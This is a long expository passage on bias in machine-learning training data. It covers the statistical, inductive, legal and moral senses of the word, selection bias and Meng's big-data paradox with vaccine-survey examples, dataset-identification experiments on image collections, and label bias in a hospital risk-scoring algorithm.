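# Bias in training data: whether it can be removed, and what "fair" means in different settings

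## What it means to say that data are biased

Machine learning software derives its rules from recorded examples instead of having a programmer write them by hand. Employers use it to sort job applications, and hospitals use it to read scans. Some of the records it learns from leave people out or describe them wrongly, while others accurately describe a situation that was already unjust. Researchers and regulators use "bias in training data" for all of these cases, and much of their disagreement over whether such bias can be removed arises because they do not all mean the same thing by the term.

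An engineering company, for example, wants a program to sort its job applicants and has kept ten years of personnel files. These files are the training data, the recorded examples from which the program learns. Each file contains features, the facts the program may use as inputs: degree, years of experience, previous employer and postcode. Each file also has a label, the recorded answer that the program learns to predict. Here the label is the manager's decision to hire or reject. The finished program, or model, uses a new applicant's features to predict what a manager would have decided. Its target population, the people on whom the company will use it, is next year's applicants, who may differ from those of the past ten years.

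The label records a manager's decision, not whether the applicant would have done the job well. If managers turned down capable women, a model that predicts their decisions perfectly will turn down capable women too. Sex, like ethnicity and age, is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which law or morality restricts unequal treatment. The company could delete the column for sex, but another feature may act as a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for something else. A women's college on the CV reveals an applicant's sex almost as well as the column did, and a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. Abeba Birhane, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, writes that the scandals that brought the problem to public attention include one over an Amazon recruitment algorithm that penalised women. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson 2024), a survey of the philosophical literature, opens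 with an imaginary program that learns from past admissions and rejects a woman from a graduate course in mathematics.

The engineering company has to ask whether it can remove the bias from its files or only reduce it. It also has to ask what a fair model would do with these applicants for this job, given that researchers define fairness in several conflicting ways. Neither question has a clear answer while the word "bias" is used in several senses at once.

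### Four meanings of one word

In an excerpt from *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) printed in Princeton Alumni Weekly, the philosopher Thomas Kelly traces the modern uses of the word "bias" to English lawn bowls in the 1500s. Makers weighted one side of the ball, usually with lead, so that it ran in a curve, and much of the interest of the game came from this bias. People still use the word to mean a pull in some direction, but they disagree about whether the pull is a fault. In 2020 Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on language software and found that the papers' definitions of bias were often vague or inconsistent (cited in Choi, Choi and Jang, *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, 2026).

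In statistics, bias is systematic error. If θ is the true value of some quantity and θ̂ is an estimate of it, the bias is E[θ̂] − θ, the average of the estimate over many repetitions minus the true value. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) distinguish this from random error, which may distort any single result but balances out on average. Suppose that one interviewer at the engineering company makes recording errors that are too high as often as they are too low. Over thousands of files, these errors cancel out. Another interviewer marks every applicant with a foreign accent five points too low. The bias for those applicants is −5, and collecting ten times as many files from the same interviewer would not change it. In this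 sense, the word implies no moral judgment and can apply even to a bathroom scale.

Designers of learning programs also use "bias" to mean the assumptions that a program needs before it can learn anything. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without such assumptions cannot generalise to cases it has not seen. Suppose the company's files held only three yes-or-no features: a degree, five years' experience and a good reference. This gives 2³ = 8 possible kinds of applicant. A hiring rule assigns "hire" or "reject" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose also that the files cover six of the eight kinds, and that managers always made the same decision about applicants of the same kind. Only 2² = 4 of the 256 rules agree with all the files, one for each combination of decisions on the two missing kinds, so for either missing kind, two of these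 rules give "hire" and two give "reject". More features make the numbers larger, but as long as every rule is allowed, exactly half of the rules that fit the data give each decision on any kind of applicant missing from the files. To choose between them, the program needs an assumption from outside the files, for example that a good reference never counts against an applicant.

Researchers call such an assumption an inductive bias. Human vision depends on one too. Johnson gives the example of shaded circles on a flat page, which people see as bumps and hollows because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. This assumption is usually right but sometimes produces an illusion. A bad assumption can do more harm in machine learning. Utgoff and Mitchell pointed out in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (1982) that if a program's fixed language for describing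 concepts doesn't suit the task, the program may be unable to describe the right concept, and therefore unable to learn it. A designer can replace an assumption with a better one, but removing them all would leave a program that only looks up old files. Anyone who wants machine learning without bias must therefore mean something else by "bias".

Most people who read that an algorithm is biased take it to mean that the algorithm treats a group unjustly. Schwartz and colleagues describe two forms of unjust treatment that US courts recognise. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably than others in a similar situation because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. In hiring, federal enforcement agencies generally regard it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is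 below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. If the engineering company hires 20% of the men who apply and 12% of the women, the ratio is 0.6, which is below the 0.8 threshold. Such a disparity can arise without anyone intending it. Johnson imagines an evaluator who uses only standardised test scores and deliberately avoids any information about sex. If women score lower because access to test preparation is unequal, Johnson argues, the evaluator's method can still be a form of gender bias, even though every score is correct.

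A file with no false entries can therefore still be called biased, in the remaining sense of the word: it accurately records an unjust world. Suppose that schools in the region steered girls away from engineering for decades, so that fewer women hold a degree that the job really does require. The company's files record this correctly. Choi and colleagues compare two ways of judging such a record. The first defines bias as the gap between the real world and the world as a person or a model interprets it. The second defines it as the gap between an ideal world and that interpretation. Their example is a prediction that people from developing countries have less schooling than people from developed ones. If the statistics support this, the prediction is unbiased compared with reality but biased compared with a world in which schooling is equal. Schwartz and colleagues trace many such records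 to systemic or historical bias, in which an institution's ordinary procedures favour some groups over others, often because most people in it follow the existing rules, without conscious prejudice.

The kind of bias matters because the remedies can work against each other. Adding five points back to the marks of applicants with foreign accents makes the files more accurate and more just, but undoing the legacy of the schools makes them a less accurate record of who holds a degree.

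### Bias as departure from a standard

Several philosophers have looked for what these uses have in common. Danks and London (2017) make the simplest proposal in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, where they write that the word "simply refers to deviation from a standard." An estimate that deviates from the true population value has a statistical bias, and a judgement that deviates from a moral norm has a moral one; legal and social biases follow the same pattern. The same thing can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Their example is a self-driving car whose training data come entirely from Pittsburgh. The data are biased relative to driving in the United States as a whole, since the car will learn regional habits, but they may have no statistical bias relative to driving in Pittsburgh.

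Danks and London also point out that developers might deliberately use statistically biased data to make a system that is unbiased by a moral standard. Suppose a model will help allocate healthcare, so that its decisions shape the future population, and suppose the present distribution of care is morally objectionable. The developers might then train the model on data that reflect the distribution they want to see.

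Johnson quotes a more demanding definition from Kelly's book, in which bias is a "systematic departure" from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. "Systematic" excludes accidents and random slips. The definition helps to explain why people argue so much about bias. Someone who calls a newspaper biased applies a norm that the editor may not accept, and each will find the other at fault by their own norms. Kelly also allows for a neutral use of the word. The review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that calling a coin biased only reports that it departs from the pattern of a fair coin, unlike calling a referee biased, which is a criticism.

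Both definitions seem too broad. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, object that Danks and London's definition would count every crime as a bias, because it deviates from the standard of legal behaviour, as well as an athlete's failure to reach the required time at a trial. Kelly's word "systematic" excludes some such cases but not all. People who always make the same mistake in long division depart systematically from a standard of correctness, but nobody would call them biased. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds the example of an incompetent basketball referee who misapplies one rule in the same way to both teams and so favours neither. Kelly replies that he is offering an explication, a sharpened version of a loose everyday concept for use in theory, which may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases. The reviewer does not accept that these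 cases are marginal.

Kelly himself suggests a way to narrow the definition by noting that bias typically breaks a symmetry, a requirement to treat like cases alike. Waters and Honenberger define bias entirely as the breaking of a symmetry. By their definition, a referee who calls fouls on only one team is biased, but the evenly incompetent referee is not. They also count a mismatch between a representation and the thing it represents as a broken symmetry. Since a dataset is a representation, nearly every systematic departure of a dataset from its subject still counts as a bias.

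Philosophers still disagree about what bias is. Johnson defends a rival, functional account, in which bias is whatever allows a mind or a program to reach one conclusion when the evidence leaves several open. In a reply to critics, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), Kelly answers that many paradigmatic cases of bias do not involve such evidence. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, rejects the neutral sense of "bias" entirely. Johnson's account fits Mitchell's inductive bias very well, but it applies to whatever draws conclusions, and personnel files do not draw any. For the contents of a dataset, systematic departure from a standard is the more useful definition, provided that one also specifies what is being judged. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) describes a poll confined to a single city that happens, unknown to the pollster, to mirror the whole country. The outcome was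 unbiased even though the process was biased. A company that inspects only its finished files could likewise miss a biased collection method that will distort next year's files.

### Ninety per cent of the nurses

In a hypothetical set of photographs of nurses used to train an image program, 90% of the nurses are women. Data USA's *Registered nurses* puts the share of women among registered nurses in the United States in 2024 at 87.8%, which is 2.2 percentage points lower. Whether chance could explain the gap depends on the number of photographs. If there are 200, drawn at random from American nurses, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is √(0.878 × 0.122 / 200), or about 2.3 points, so a gap this size could easily arise by chance. With 10,000 photographs, the standard error falls to about 0.33 points. The gap is then nearly seven times the standard error, and the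 collection slightly but systematically over-represents women.

The same photographs give different results when compared with other standards. Women make up 85% of nurses worldwide, according to the World Health Organization figures in The Week's *International Nurses Day* (2025), so the collection's share of women is five points too high to represent the global profession. It would be thirty points too high for a country where 40% of nurses were men. It is forty points too high for someone who thinks pictures of nurses should show men and women equally often, perhaps because such pictures influence who considers the career. These comparisons also cover only one feature. A collection could match American employment exactly in its share of women and still show every woman in a junior uniform.

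The size of a gap also does not determine how morally serious it is. Danks and London cite aerospace engineering, where 7.8% of workers are women, and speech and language pathology, where 97% are. Both differ from the general population, and people often take such differences as a sign of something morally wrong. But they note that workplaces have a history of discriminating against women and not against men, so a shortage of women is better evidence of discrimination than a shortage of men. Even so, we cannot judge from the numbers alone, since something objectionable may also be keeping men out of speech pathology. The same caution applies to the missing men in the nursing photographs.

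### Why no dataset is unbiased in itself

To call a dataset biased is to claim that it departs systematically from some standard, so a dataset can be biased or unbiased only relative to a standard. A person has to choose that standard, because the dataset does not contain it. Nothing in the ten thousand photographs, for example, determines whether to compare them with American hospitals, with the world's hospitals or with an even split. Reasonable people may choose standards that conflict, and every possible dataset is then biased by at least one of them, since no collection can be both 87.8% women and 50% women.

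Philosophers dispute the opening definition, mainly because it covers too much, but narrowing it does not help an opponent of the argument. Even if bias means only a broken symmetry, somebody still has to decide which cases are alike. Statistics supports the claim that data do not contain their own standard. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that different types of bias may have very similar effects on data, so analysts generally do not know which types they are facing, and their interpretation depends on prior assumptions. At the engineering company, for example, a low share of women among recruits could come from prejudiced managers or from a shortage of qualified women in the region, and a simple table of decisions by sex would look the same in either case. The claim that standards conflict is more limited, because it holds only where the world differs from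 the ideal. If half of all nurses were women, a collection could match both actual employment and parity.

Once someone has named a standard, bias can be measured as a departure from it, and even readers who would prefer another standard can check the result. Choi and colleagues tested whether language models misrepresent the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. In one test, they asked four models to vote as each country's representative on 66 draft resolutions that had failed, then compared the answers with the real votes. They chose the real voting record as their standard because they thought it unrealistic to assume that all countries behave alike. If Britain had voted against a resolution and the model voted in favour, Britain's score rose by one point; for the opposite mistake, it fell by one. A positive total means the model made the country look more supportive than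 it was, and a negative total means it made the country look more hostile.

### Errors by any sensible standard

A data engineer might object that some flaws in data are errors whatever one's view of justice. Examples are a duplicate scan in a hospital archive and a scan of a healthy lung labelled "pneumonia". On this view, removing such errors makes the archive better in itself.

*A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) formalises this intuition. It covers 35 types of fault in databases and defines a data error as a mismatch between the intended and the actual representation of something in the real world, so that the value in the database differs from the correct one. Its sample employee database includes a salary of −65,000 and one woman who appears twice, as "Jessica, Jones" and "Jessica J." The catalogue classes bias, along with outliers, as an "error indicator",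 a statistical pattern that hints at an error but requires judgement before anyone can call it one. On this view, data engineers can repair a large class of faults without settling any philosophical questions, but whether a bias is an error remains open to argument.

But the definition of an error already contains a standard, in the word "intended". Two entries for a patient who came to hospital twice are a duplication in a register of patients but correct in a register of visits. Engineers sometimes copy rare examples on purpose, so that a model gives them more weight. For the mislabelled lung, the standard is the true diagnosis, which goes unnoticed only because nobody has proposed another. Some errors count as errors by every standard that anyone holds for the purpose at hand. Bias is still relative to a standard, but the objection shows that this matters much less in practice for such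 errors. The engineering company can merge duplicate files and correct false dates of birth without first deciding what a just workforce looks like.

Labeling errors are a bias in the statistician's sense when they follow a pattern, for instance when one clinic that serves mostly elderly patients repeatedly makes the same mistake. If wrong labels fall at random across a hospital's scans, they add noise rather than bias and make the model less accurate for everybody.

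### Three positions on removing bias

Many engineers regard bias as a defect that they can measure and correct. Their main tools, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, are changing the data before training (for example, by giving some examples more weight), constraining the model during training, and adjusting its predictions afterwards. Some speak of eliminating bias altogether. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), which presents a method for language models, has "bias elimination" in its full title. Yet it formally defines bias as a systematic deviation from a reference distribution of "intended, justified, or normatively fair responses", so somebody must first supply that reference. Danks and London accept a form of the repair view. If developers know the nature of a distortion that they cannot remove from the data, they can build an opposite distortion into the processing, so that the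 system is unbiased overall. The engineering company could add five points to the marks of applicants with foreign accents, for example, but it would have to know that the interviewer had taken off exactly five.

Writing for NIST, Schwartz and colleagues say it is "not possible to achieve zero risk of bias in an AI system", and they set the goal of identifying, measuring, managing and reducing it. They argue that bias comes from more than the training data, because institutions and the people who design and use a system also bring their habits into it. Much human bias is implicit, so knowing about it does not give people control over it, and no existing practice or combination of practices solves the whole problem. Their claim is about the risk in a whole system, including its users, so repairing one known fault in one dataset would not refute it. They also don't think all bias is harmful,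 since online shops deliberately model their customers' implicit preferences.

Others hold that nobody can say whether bias can be removed until someone names a standard. Danks and London call a bare accusation of bias "uninformative" because it leaves out the norm in question, the size of the deviation and whether the deviation is objectionable. They are most doubtful that bias can be removed when a protected attribute carries useful statistical information. A developer must then either violate a moral or legal norm by using the attribute or accept statistical deviations by ignoring it, so an "unbiased" system would be impossible. Waters and Honenberger ask anyone who alleges bias to specify which symmetry is broken and whether the break is undesirable in that context. People who hold this view can agree that repairs work and that some risk always remains. They would add that the engineering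 company's files may be a perfectly accurate record of its managers' decisions but a poor guide to its applicants' abilities, and that a consultant who offers to remove the bias should first ask which of the two the company wants the data to represent.

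## How collection and sampling bias data

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) distinguishes seven sources of harm. Historical bias arises when the data are accurate but the world they describe leads a model to harmful results. Representation bias arises when the data contain too few examples of some of the people on whom the system will be used. Measurement bias comes from features or labels that are poor proxies for what the developers want to know, such as arrests for crimes. Aggregation bias arises when a single model serves groups for whom the same facts mean different things. Learning bias comes from the training method, for instance when it raises overall accuracy while making the model less accurate for a small group. Evaluation bias occurs when developers test a model on data that do not resemble its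 eventual users. Deployment bias occurs when people use a model for a purpose its developers did not intend.

Representation bias concerns who is included in the data. Suresh and Guttag describe three ways it can arise. First, developers may collect data from the wrong population. Records from Boston may not represent people in Indianapolis, or in Boston thirty years later. Second, the right population may include few members of some group. If pregnant people make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, even a perfect sample would give a model little data about them. Third, developers may sample the population unevenly. A model of an infectious disease may be meant for all adults, even though medical data exist only for those who seemed ill enough for further tests.

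### Why more data does not cure selection bias

The uneven reach in the last example produces selection bias, a systematic error that occurs because inclusion in the data is related to the quantity of interest. It behaves differently from random sampling error.

Suppose that 10% of adults who catch a disease become severely ill, and a health agency wants to estimate this figure. If it samples infected adults at random, the standard error shrinks as the sample grows, from 3 percentage points with 100 adults to 0.03 percentage points with a million.

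Suppose the agency uses hospital records instead, and hospitals test half of the severe cases but only a tenth of the mild ones. Of every 1,000 infected adults, 100 are severely ill and 900 are not, so the records will contain 50 severe cases and 90 mild ones, which makes the severe share 50/140, or about 36%. A thousand times as many records from the same hospitals would make the estimate more precise but leave it near 36%, when the true share is 10%.

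How much a skewed sample harms a model depends on why people end up in the data. If hospital data includes too many old people but is representative within each age group, a model that uses age as a feature can still learn the right risk for each age, provided it has enough examples of each. If people are in the data because they are severely ill, the model will overstate the risk at every age.

### Meng's identity

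Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error that selection causes in an average. Take a population of N people, of whom n are in the data, so that f = n/N is the fraction recorded. Let G be the quantity of interest, and let R be 1 for each person in the data and 0 for everyone else. Then

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here the error is the average of G in the data minus its average in the population, ρ is the correlation between R and G across the population, and σ is the standard deviation of G, which measures how much people differ in G.

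The formula takes only a few lines of algebra. The average in the data equals the population average of R × G divided by the population average of R, which is f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. That covariance is ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the middle term. None of this assumes anything about how the data came together, only that the recorded values are correct. (Wrong labels are a separate problem.)

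Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election, which had about 231.6 million eligible voters. From a large election survey, Meng estimated that the correlation between responding and intending to vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005, meaning that Trump's supporters were very slightly less likely to respond. If we assume for simplicity that half the voters support him, σ is 0.5. When f is 1%, or about 2.3 million responses, the middle term is √99, or about 9.95, and the size of the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people has a typical error of 0.5/√400, which is also 2.5 points, so it estimates Trump's share about as accurately as the 2.3 million self-selected responses.

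In this example, a correlation of 0.005 means that 0.95% of Trump's supporters respond, compared with 1.05% of everyone else, a gap that no pollster would notice. Treating the 2.3 million responses as a random sample would give a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points, but the estimate would be about 76 standard errors from the truth. Meng calls this the big data paradox, in which a larger biased sample makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

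The middle term shrinks as f grows, but if a pollster doubles the responses through the same channel, the correlation usually changes too. Suppose the response rates rise to 1.9% and 2.1%. The middle term falls from 9.95 to 7, the correlation rises from 0.005 to about 0.007, and the error is still 2.5 points. The error disappears only as the collection approaches the whole population. If the correlation were 0.05, even data on half of all eligible voters, about 115 million people, would be no more accurate than 400 random responses. Near-complete administrative records can also leave out a particular group. The US unemployment insurance records that Meng mentions cover more than 90% of the workforce but exclude every federal employer.

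Random sampling works because it keeps the correlation between whether people are sampled and how they would answer tiny, at around 1/√N, where N is the population size. For the roughly 140 million people who voted in 2016, this is about 0.00008. When people choose whether to respond, nothing keeps the correlation that small, and the larger the country, the more a given correlation increases the error relative to that of a random sample of the same size. In the 2016 survey, Trump's actual vote share tended to fall furthest outside the usual margin of error in the states with the most voters.

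Nobody can calculate ρ from the collected data alone, because the data leave out everyone with R = 0. Researchers can see the error only when they have an outside benchmark, such as an election result. Meng's formula applies only to averages, and he treats predictions about individuals as a separate and harder problem. A model trained on self-selected records can be wrong in more ways than an average can.

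### A quarter of a million answers a week

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses given in the American vaccination campaign of 2021, which provided a benchmark for checking surveys. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the count with three online surveys that had asked adults whether they were vaccinated. The Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University invited Facebook users to take its survey and received about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey received about 75,000 per round. The third survey, by Axios and the polling company Ipsos, had only about 1,000, from a panel that Ipsos had recruited by sampling postal addresses.

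By mid-May the Facebook survey was 17 percentage points too high and the Census survey 14, while the small panel was off by 4.2. The panel's margin of error contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Facebook survey's margins were too narrow to see on a graph, and they missed the official figure. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were as informative about the national rate as fewer than 10 random ones.

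The survey overestimated vaccine uptake partly because of who answered it. Even after its operators gave extra weight to under-represented ages and sexes, people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, were nearly 20 points short of their share of the population. Weighting by education and race would have helped, but the Census Bureau weighted by both and still overestimated uptake by more than ten points in late May. Weights can correct only for recorded characteristics, so the error remains if vaccinated people are more willing to answer surveys than unvaccinated people of the same age, race and education. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship was one of the missing characteristics.

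In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defended the Facebook survey, which they had helped to design and run. They accept that it overestimated vaccination, but object that it was built to detect local changes quickly and that a steady bias cancels out when one week's figure is subtracted from the next. This defence is weak for vaccination because the survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated the rise as well as the level. Their case is stronger for ranking the states, which might guide where to send resources. In March, when uptake was similarly low everywhere, the survey's ranking agreed poorly with the CDC's, but by May the rank correlation was close to 0.8. Reinhart and Tibshirani calculate that even on a bad day in March, matching the survey's ranking would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people. The same responses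 were therefore almost worthless for estimating vaccination levels but valuable for ranking states, as one would expect if bias is always relative to a standard.

When the correlation in Meng's formula is calculated from a benchmark, it combines the error from surveying too many vaccinated people with the error from unvaccinated people claiming to be vaccinated. The two errors can't be separated using the correlation alone.

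Surveys outside the United States also had large errors. In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, the international version of the Facebook survey had an average error of 37% with a typical sample of 25,000, while a designed survey of 2,700 had an average error of 14%. Von Glasenapp (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, checked 34 German surveys of adults under 60 and found a median error of 9.8 points, mostly overestimates. Surveys that drew people at random and let them answer in more than one way, such as on paper or online, did best, with a typical error of 4 points. Weighting generally improved the German estimates, so it is worth doing even though it did not make the Census survey accurate.

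### Small groups in large datasets

Even a perfectly random sample contains few people with a rare combination of traits. Suppose that five traits, such as an age band, a chronic illness and a minority language, each occur independently in 10% of people. One person in 100,000 (0.1⁵) then has all five. A random sample of a million people will contain about 10 of them, and a sample of 10,000 will most likely contain none. If a developer tests a model on those 10 people, the standard error of its measured error rate could be as large as 16 percentage points. To find 1,000 such people by random sampling, the developer would need about 100 million records.

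Traits are seldom independent. Old age and chronic illness often occur together, so that combination is more common than multiplying their separate rates would suggest, and other combinations are rarer. But the number of possible combinations grows with each added trait, much faster than any dataset can grow, and most people belong to some small group if one lists enough of their traits.

Small groups also have little influence on a model's overall score, so failures on them are easy to miss. Suresh and Guttag cite Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), who found that commercial programs for analysing faces did far worse on dark-skinned women. These women made up only 7.4% of the images in one common test collection and 4.4% in a second. If a program were wrong about 35% of them and 1% of everyone else, its overall error rate on the second collection would be just 2.5%.

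### What targeted collection can fix

A developer who knows which group is missing from a dataset can collect more data on it. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men because it was trained on few examples in women. She collects more records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and its performance for women improves. Her colleague has a model that rates few women as suitable lab technicians. He collects many more women's applications, but the model doesn't improve because its labels are ratings by people who undervalue women, and the new applications are rated the same way. Targeted collection works when the existing records are accurate but too few. It would not help with the engineering company's files if managers had turned down capable women.

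For population estimates, too, money is often better spent on reaching the people a sample misses than on collecting more responses. By Meng's formula, the number of random responses a dataset is worth is proportional to 1/ρ², so cutting the correlation ρ by 20% raises that number by about 56%. Ipsos reaches some of the missing people by giving tablets and internet access to panel members who have no internet at home. These members made up about 1% of its final sample in 2021, and an ordinary online survey would have missed them.

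Over-sampling a small group makes the dataset less like the population. A developer who knows each group's relative chance of being chosen can correct for this by weighting the examples when estimating averages, while keeping the extra examples for the model to learn from. Some developers may prefer to keep the altered proportions. Suresh and Guttag suggest that over- or under-sampling might also counter historical bias, by giving the model a population without the undesirable pattern.

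The people a developer most wants to add to a dataset are often those who could be harmed most by being in it. Finding members of a missing group requires recording who belongs to it, which can mean asking about illness, ethnicity or immigration status. If only ten people in a million share a set of traits, removing their names offers them little protection, because the traits themselves identify them. Asking for consent respects these people but can reintroduce selection bias, since those who agree may differ from those who refuse. For example, a hospital that recruits patients from a mistrustful community will mainly hear from the community's least mistrustful members. Collecting data without consent would avoid this bias, but only by taking away people's choice.

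Differential privacy is a training method that limits how much a model can reveal about any one example. Suresh and Guttag report a finding by Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2019) that it also reduces the influence of under-represented examples, which makes the model less accurate on them. A developer could collect data from a small group at some risk to its members, use differential privacy to protect them, and lose part of the benefit that justified collecting the data.

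### Whom collections from the web leave out

Most large image and text collections are gathered from the web without sampling to represent a population. ImageNet, which did much to launch modern image recognition, was meant to cover natural images in general. According to Suresh and Guttag, about 45% of its 1.2 million labelled images came from the United States, and most of the rest came from elsewhere in North America or from Western Europe. Only 1% came from China and 2.1% from India, though more than a third of the world's people live in those two countries. Shankar and colleagues showed in 2017 that a program trained on ImageNet was much worse at recognising some subjects, such as bridegrooms, in pictures from Pakistan or India.

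Later collections are far larger, but each still comes from a particular source. YFCC has 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so it holds what Flickr's users chose to photograph and upload. LAION, with 2 billion images, and DataComp, with 1 billion, both draw on Common Crawl, an organisation that copies large parts of the web. People who publish little online are scarce in all three collections, and those who appear mostly in other people's pictures are shown from the point of view of whoever made the picture.

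The builders then filter what they have gathered. LAION and DataComp use CLIP, a model itself trained on images and text, to select images that match their captions. Meng counts such choices as part of the mechanism that decides who is in the data, so a filter can introduce a selection bias that the crawl did not have. Suppose a crawl contains equal numbers of images with English and Bengali captions, and the filtering model handles Bengali poorly. If it passes 30% of the English pairs and 10% of the Bengali pairs, English makes up 75% of the result. Anyone who looked only at the scores would take the discarded pairs for low-quality examples. Similarly, a text filter that favours pages resembling an encyclopedia would favour people who write in that style. To detect either effect, the builders would have to compare what they discarded with what they kept.

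### Name That Dataset

The more fairly image collections sample the visual world, the harder they should be to tell apart. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) tested this with a task called Name That Dataset. A program trained on 1,000 images from each of twelve collections had to guess which collection a new image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for blind guessing. Some of its success reflected the collections' different aims, since some held street scenes and others single objects. But when Torralba and Efros used only cropped images of cars from five collections, a program still named the source 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. One collection favoured side views of cars, and another favoured racing cars.

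Because of these differences, programs trained to recognise images containing cars scored an average of 53.4% on the collection they had learned from but 27.5% on the others.

Liu and He (2024) repeated the test in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, using YFCC, DataComp and CC, a set of 12 million captioned images from the internet. A neural network named the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4% on the same task. As a control, Liu and He split a single collection at random into three and trained a network to tell the parts apart. The network could memorise the training images but did no better than chance on new ones, so the method does not find differences where there are none. They concluded that the problem had not eased in a decade.

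The rise from 39% to 84.7% does not show that newer collections are more biased than older ones. Liu and He's network had three collections to choose from instead of twelve, a million training images from each instead of a thousand, and a much more powerful design. When Liu and He added noise to the images, blurred them or shrank them to try to rule out trivial clues, accuracy stayed well above chance.

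Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that the images still contained a trivial clue to which collection they came from. They were struck that one of Liu and He's networks, with only 7,000 adjustable numbers, scored 72.4% and easily beat the human experts. The collections store images at different sizes, and resizing them all to a common format leaves faint traces of the original size. To test whether networks use these traces, they generated meaningless textures and showed them to networks trained on the real collections. The networks assigned about 75% to 83% of the textures made at 100 × 100 pixels to DataComp, where that size is common. When they shrank all the real images to one small size before enlarging them again, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%.

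Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure differences in content alone. They used DINOv2, a model that represents images as numbers and is fairly insensitive to image size. A program sorted these representations into three clusters without being given the collection each image came from. The clusters matched the collections 46.95% of the time. Saleknia and Sabokrou call this near chance and conclude that earlier work greatly overstated the bias.

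The experiments with textures and resizing are good evidence that image size inflated the earlier scores, but the claim about content is less convincing. A result almost 14 points above chance on tens of thousands of images is too large to be random variation, and Saleknia and Sabokrou themselves find that CC has more people and interiors, DataComp more product pictures, and YFCC more outdoor scenes. Clustering also understates differences in proportion. If one collection is 60% outdoor scenes and another is 40%, a perfect division into indoor and outdoor identifies the source correctly only 60% of the time, yet a model trained on the second collection is shown a third fewer outdoor scenes.

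Captions provide similar evidence. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) had one model describe each image in words, then trained a second model to identify the collection from the description alone. The second model was right 63.8% of the time with one-sentence captions and 66.1% with longer ones, about twice the rate expected by chance. Image size may have had some influence, since the captioning model saw the pixels and may have described small or blurry images more vaguely, but it is unlikely to explain accuracy this high. The three collections probably do differ considerably in what they show, though by less than the 84.7% accuracy suggests.

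Even a perfect version of this test would compare collections only with one another. It might not distinguish two collections that both lack pictures from rural Pakistan. Torralba and Efros noted that measuring a collection against the real visual world would require another dataset to represent that world, and that dataset could be biased too. Liu and He describe the three random parts of their control experiment as truly unbiased, but they are unbiased only relative to each other, because all three came from Flickr and exclude anyone missing from it.

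## When the recorded outcome is not the real one

A dataset can include everyone it should and still record their outcomes incorrectly. Label bias is a systematic difference between the recorded label and the fact it stands for. A police force that wants to predict crime has records of arrests, which depend on where officers go and whom they stop as well as on who breaks the law. A hospital that wants to predict medical need has records of what patients' care cost. A model trained on such records learns to predict arrests or costs, just as a model trained on the engineering company's files learns to predict managers' decisions. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that label bias had a major effect on fairness across many measures, models and datasets.

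### Medical cost as a label for illness

American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product without naming it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*, citing The Wall Street Journal, identified the seller as Optum.

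The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, with race left out, to give each patient a risk score for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward the top 3% for extra care and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues also had the patients' diagnoses and laboratory results, so they could compare the scores with how ill the patients were. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At any score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

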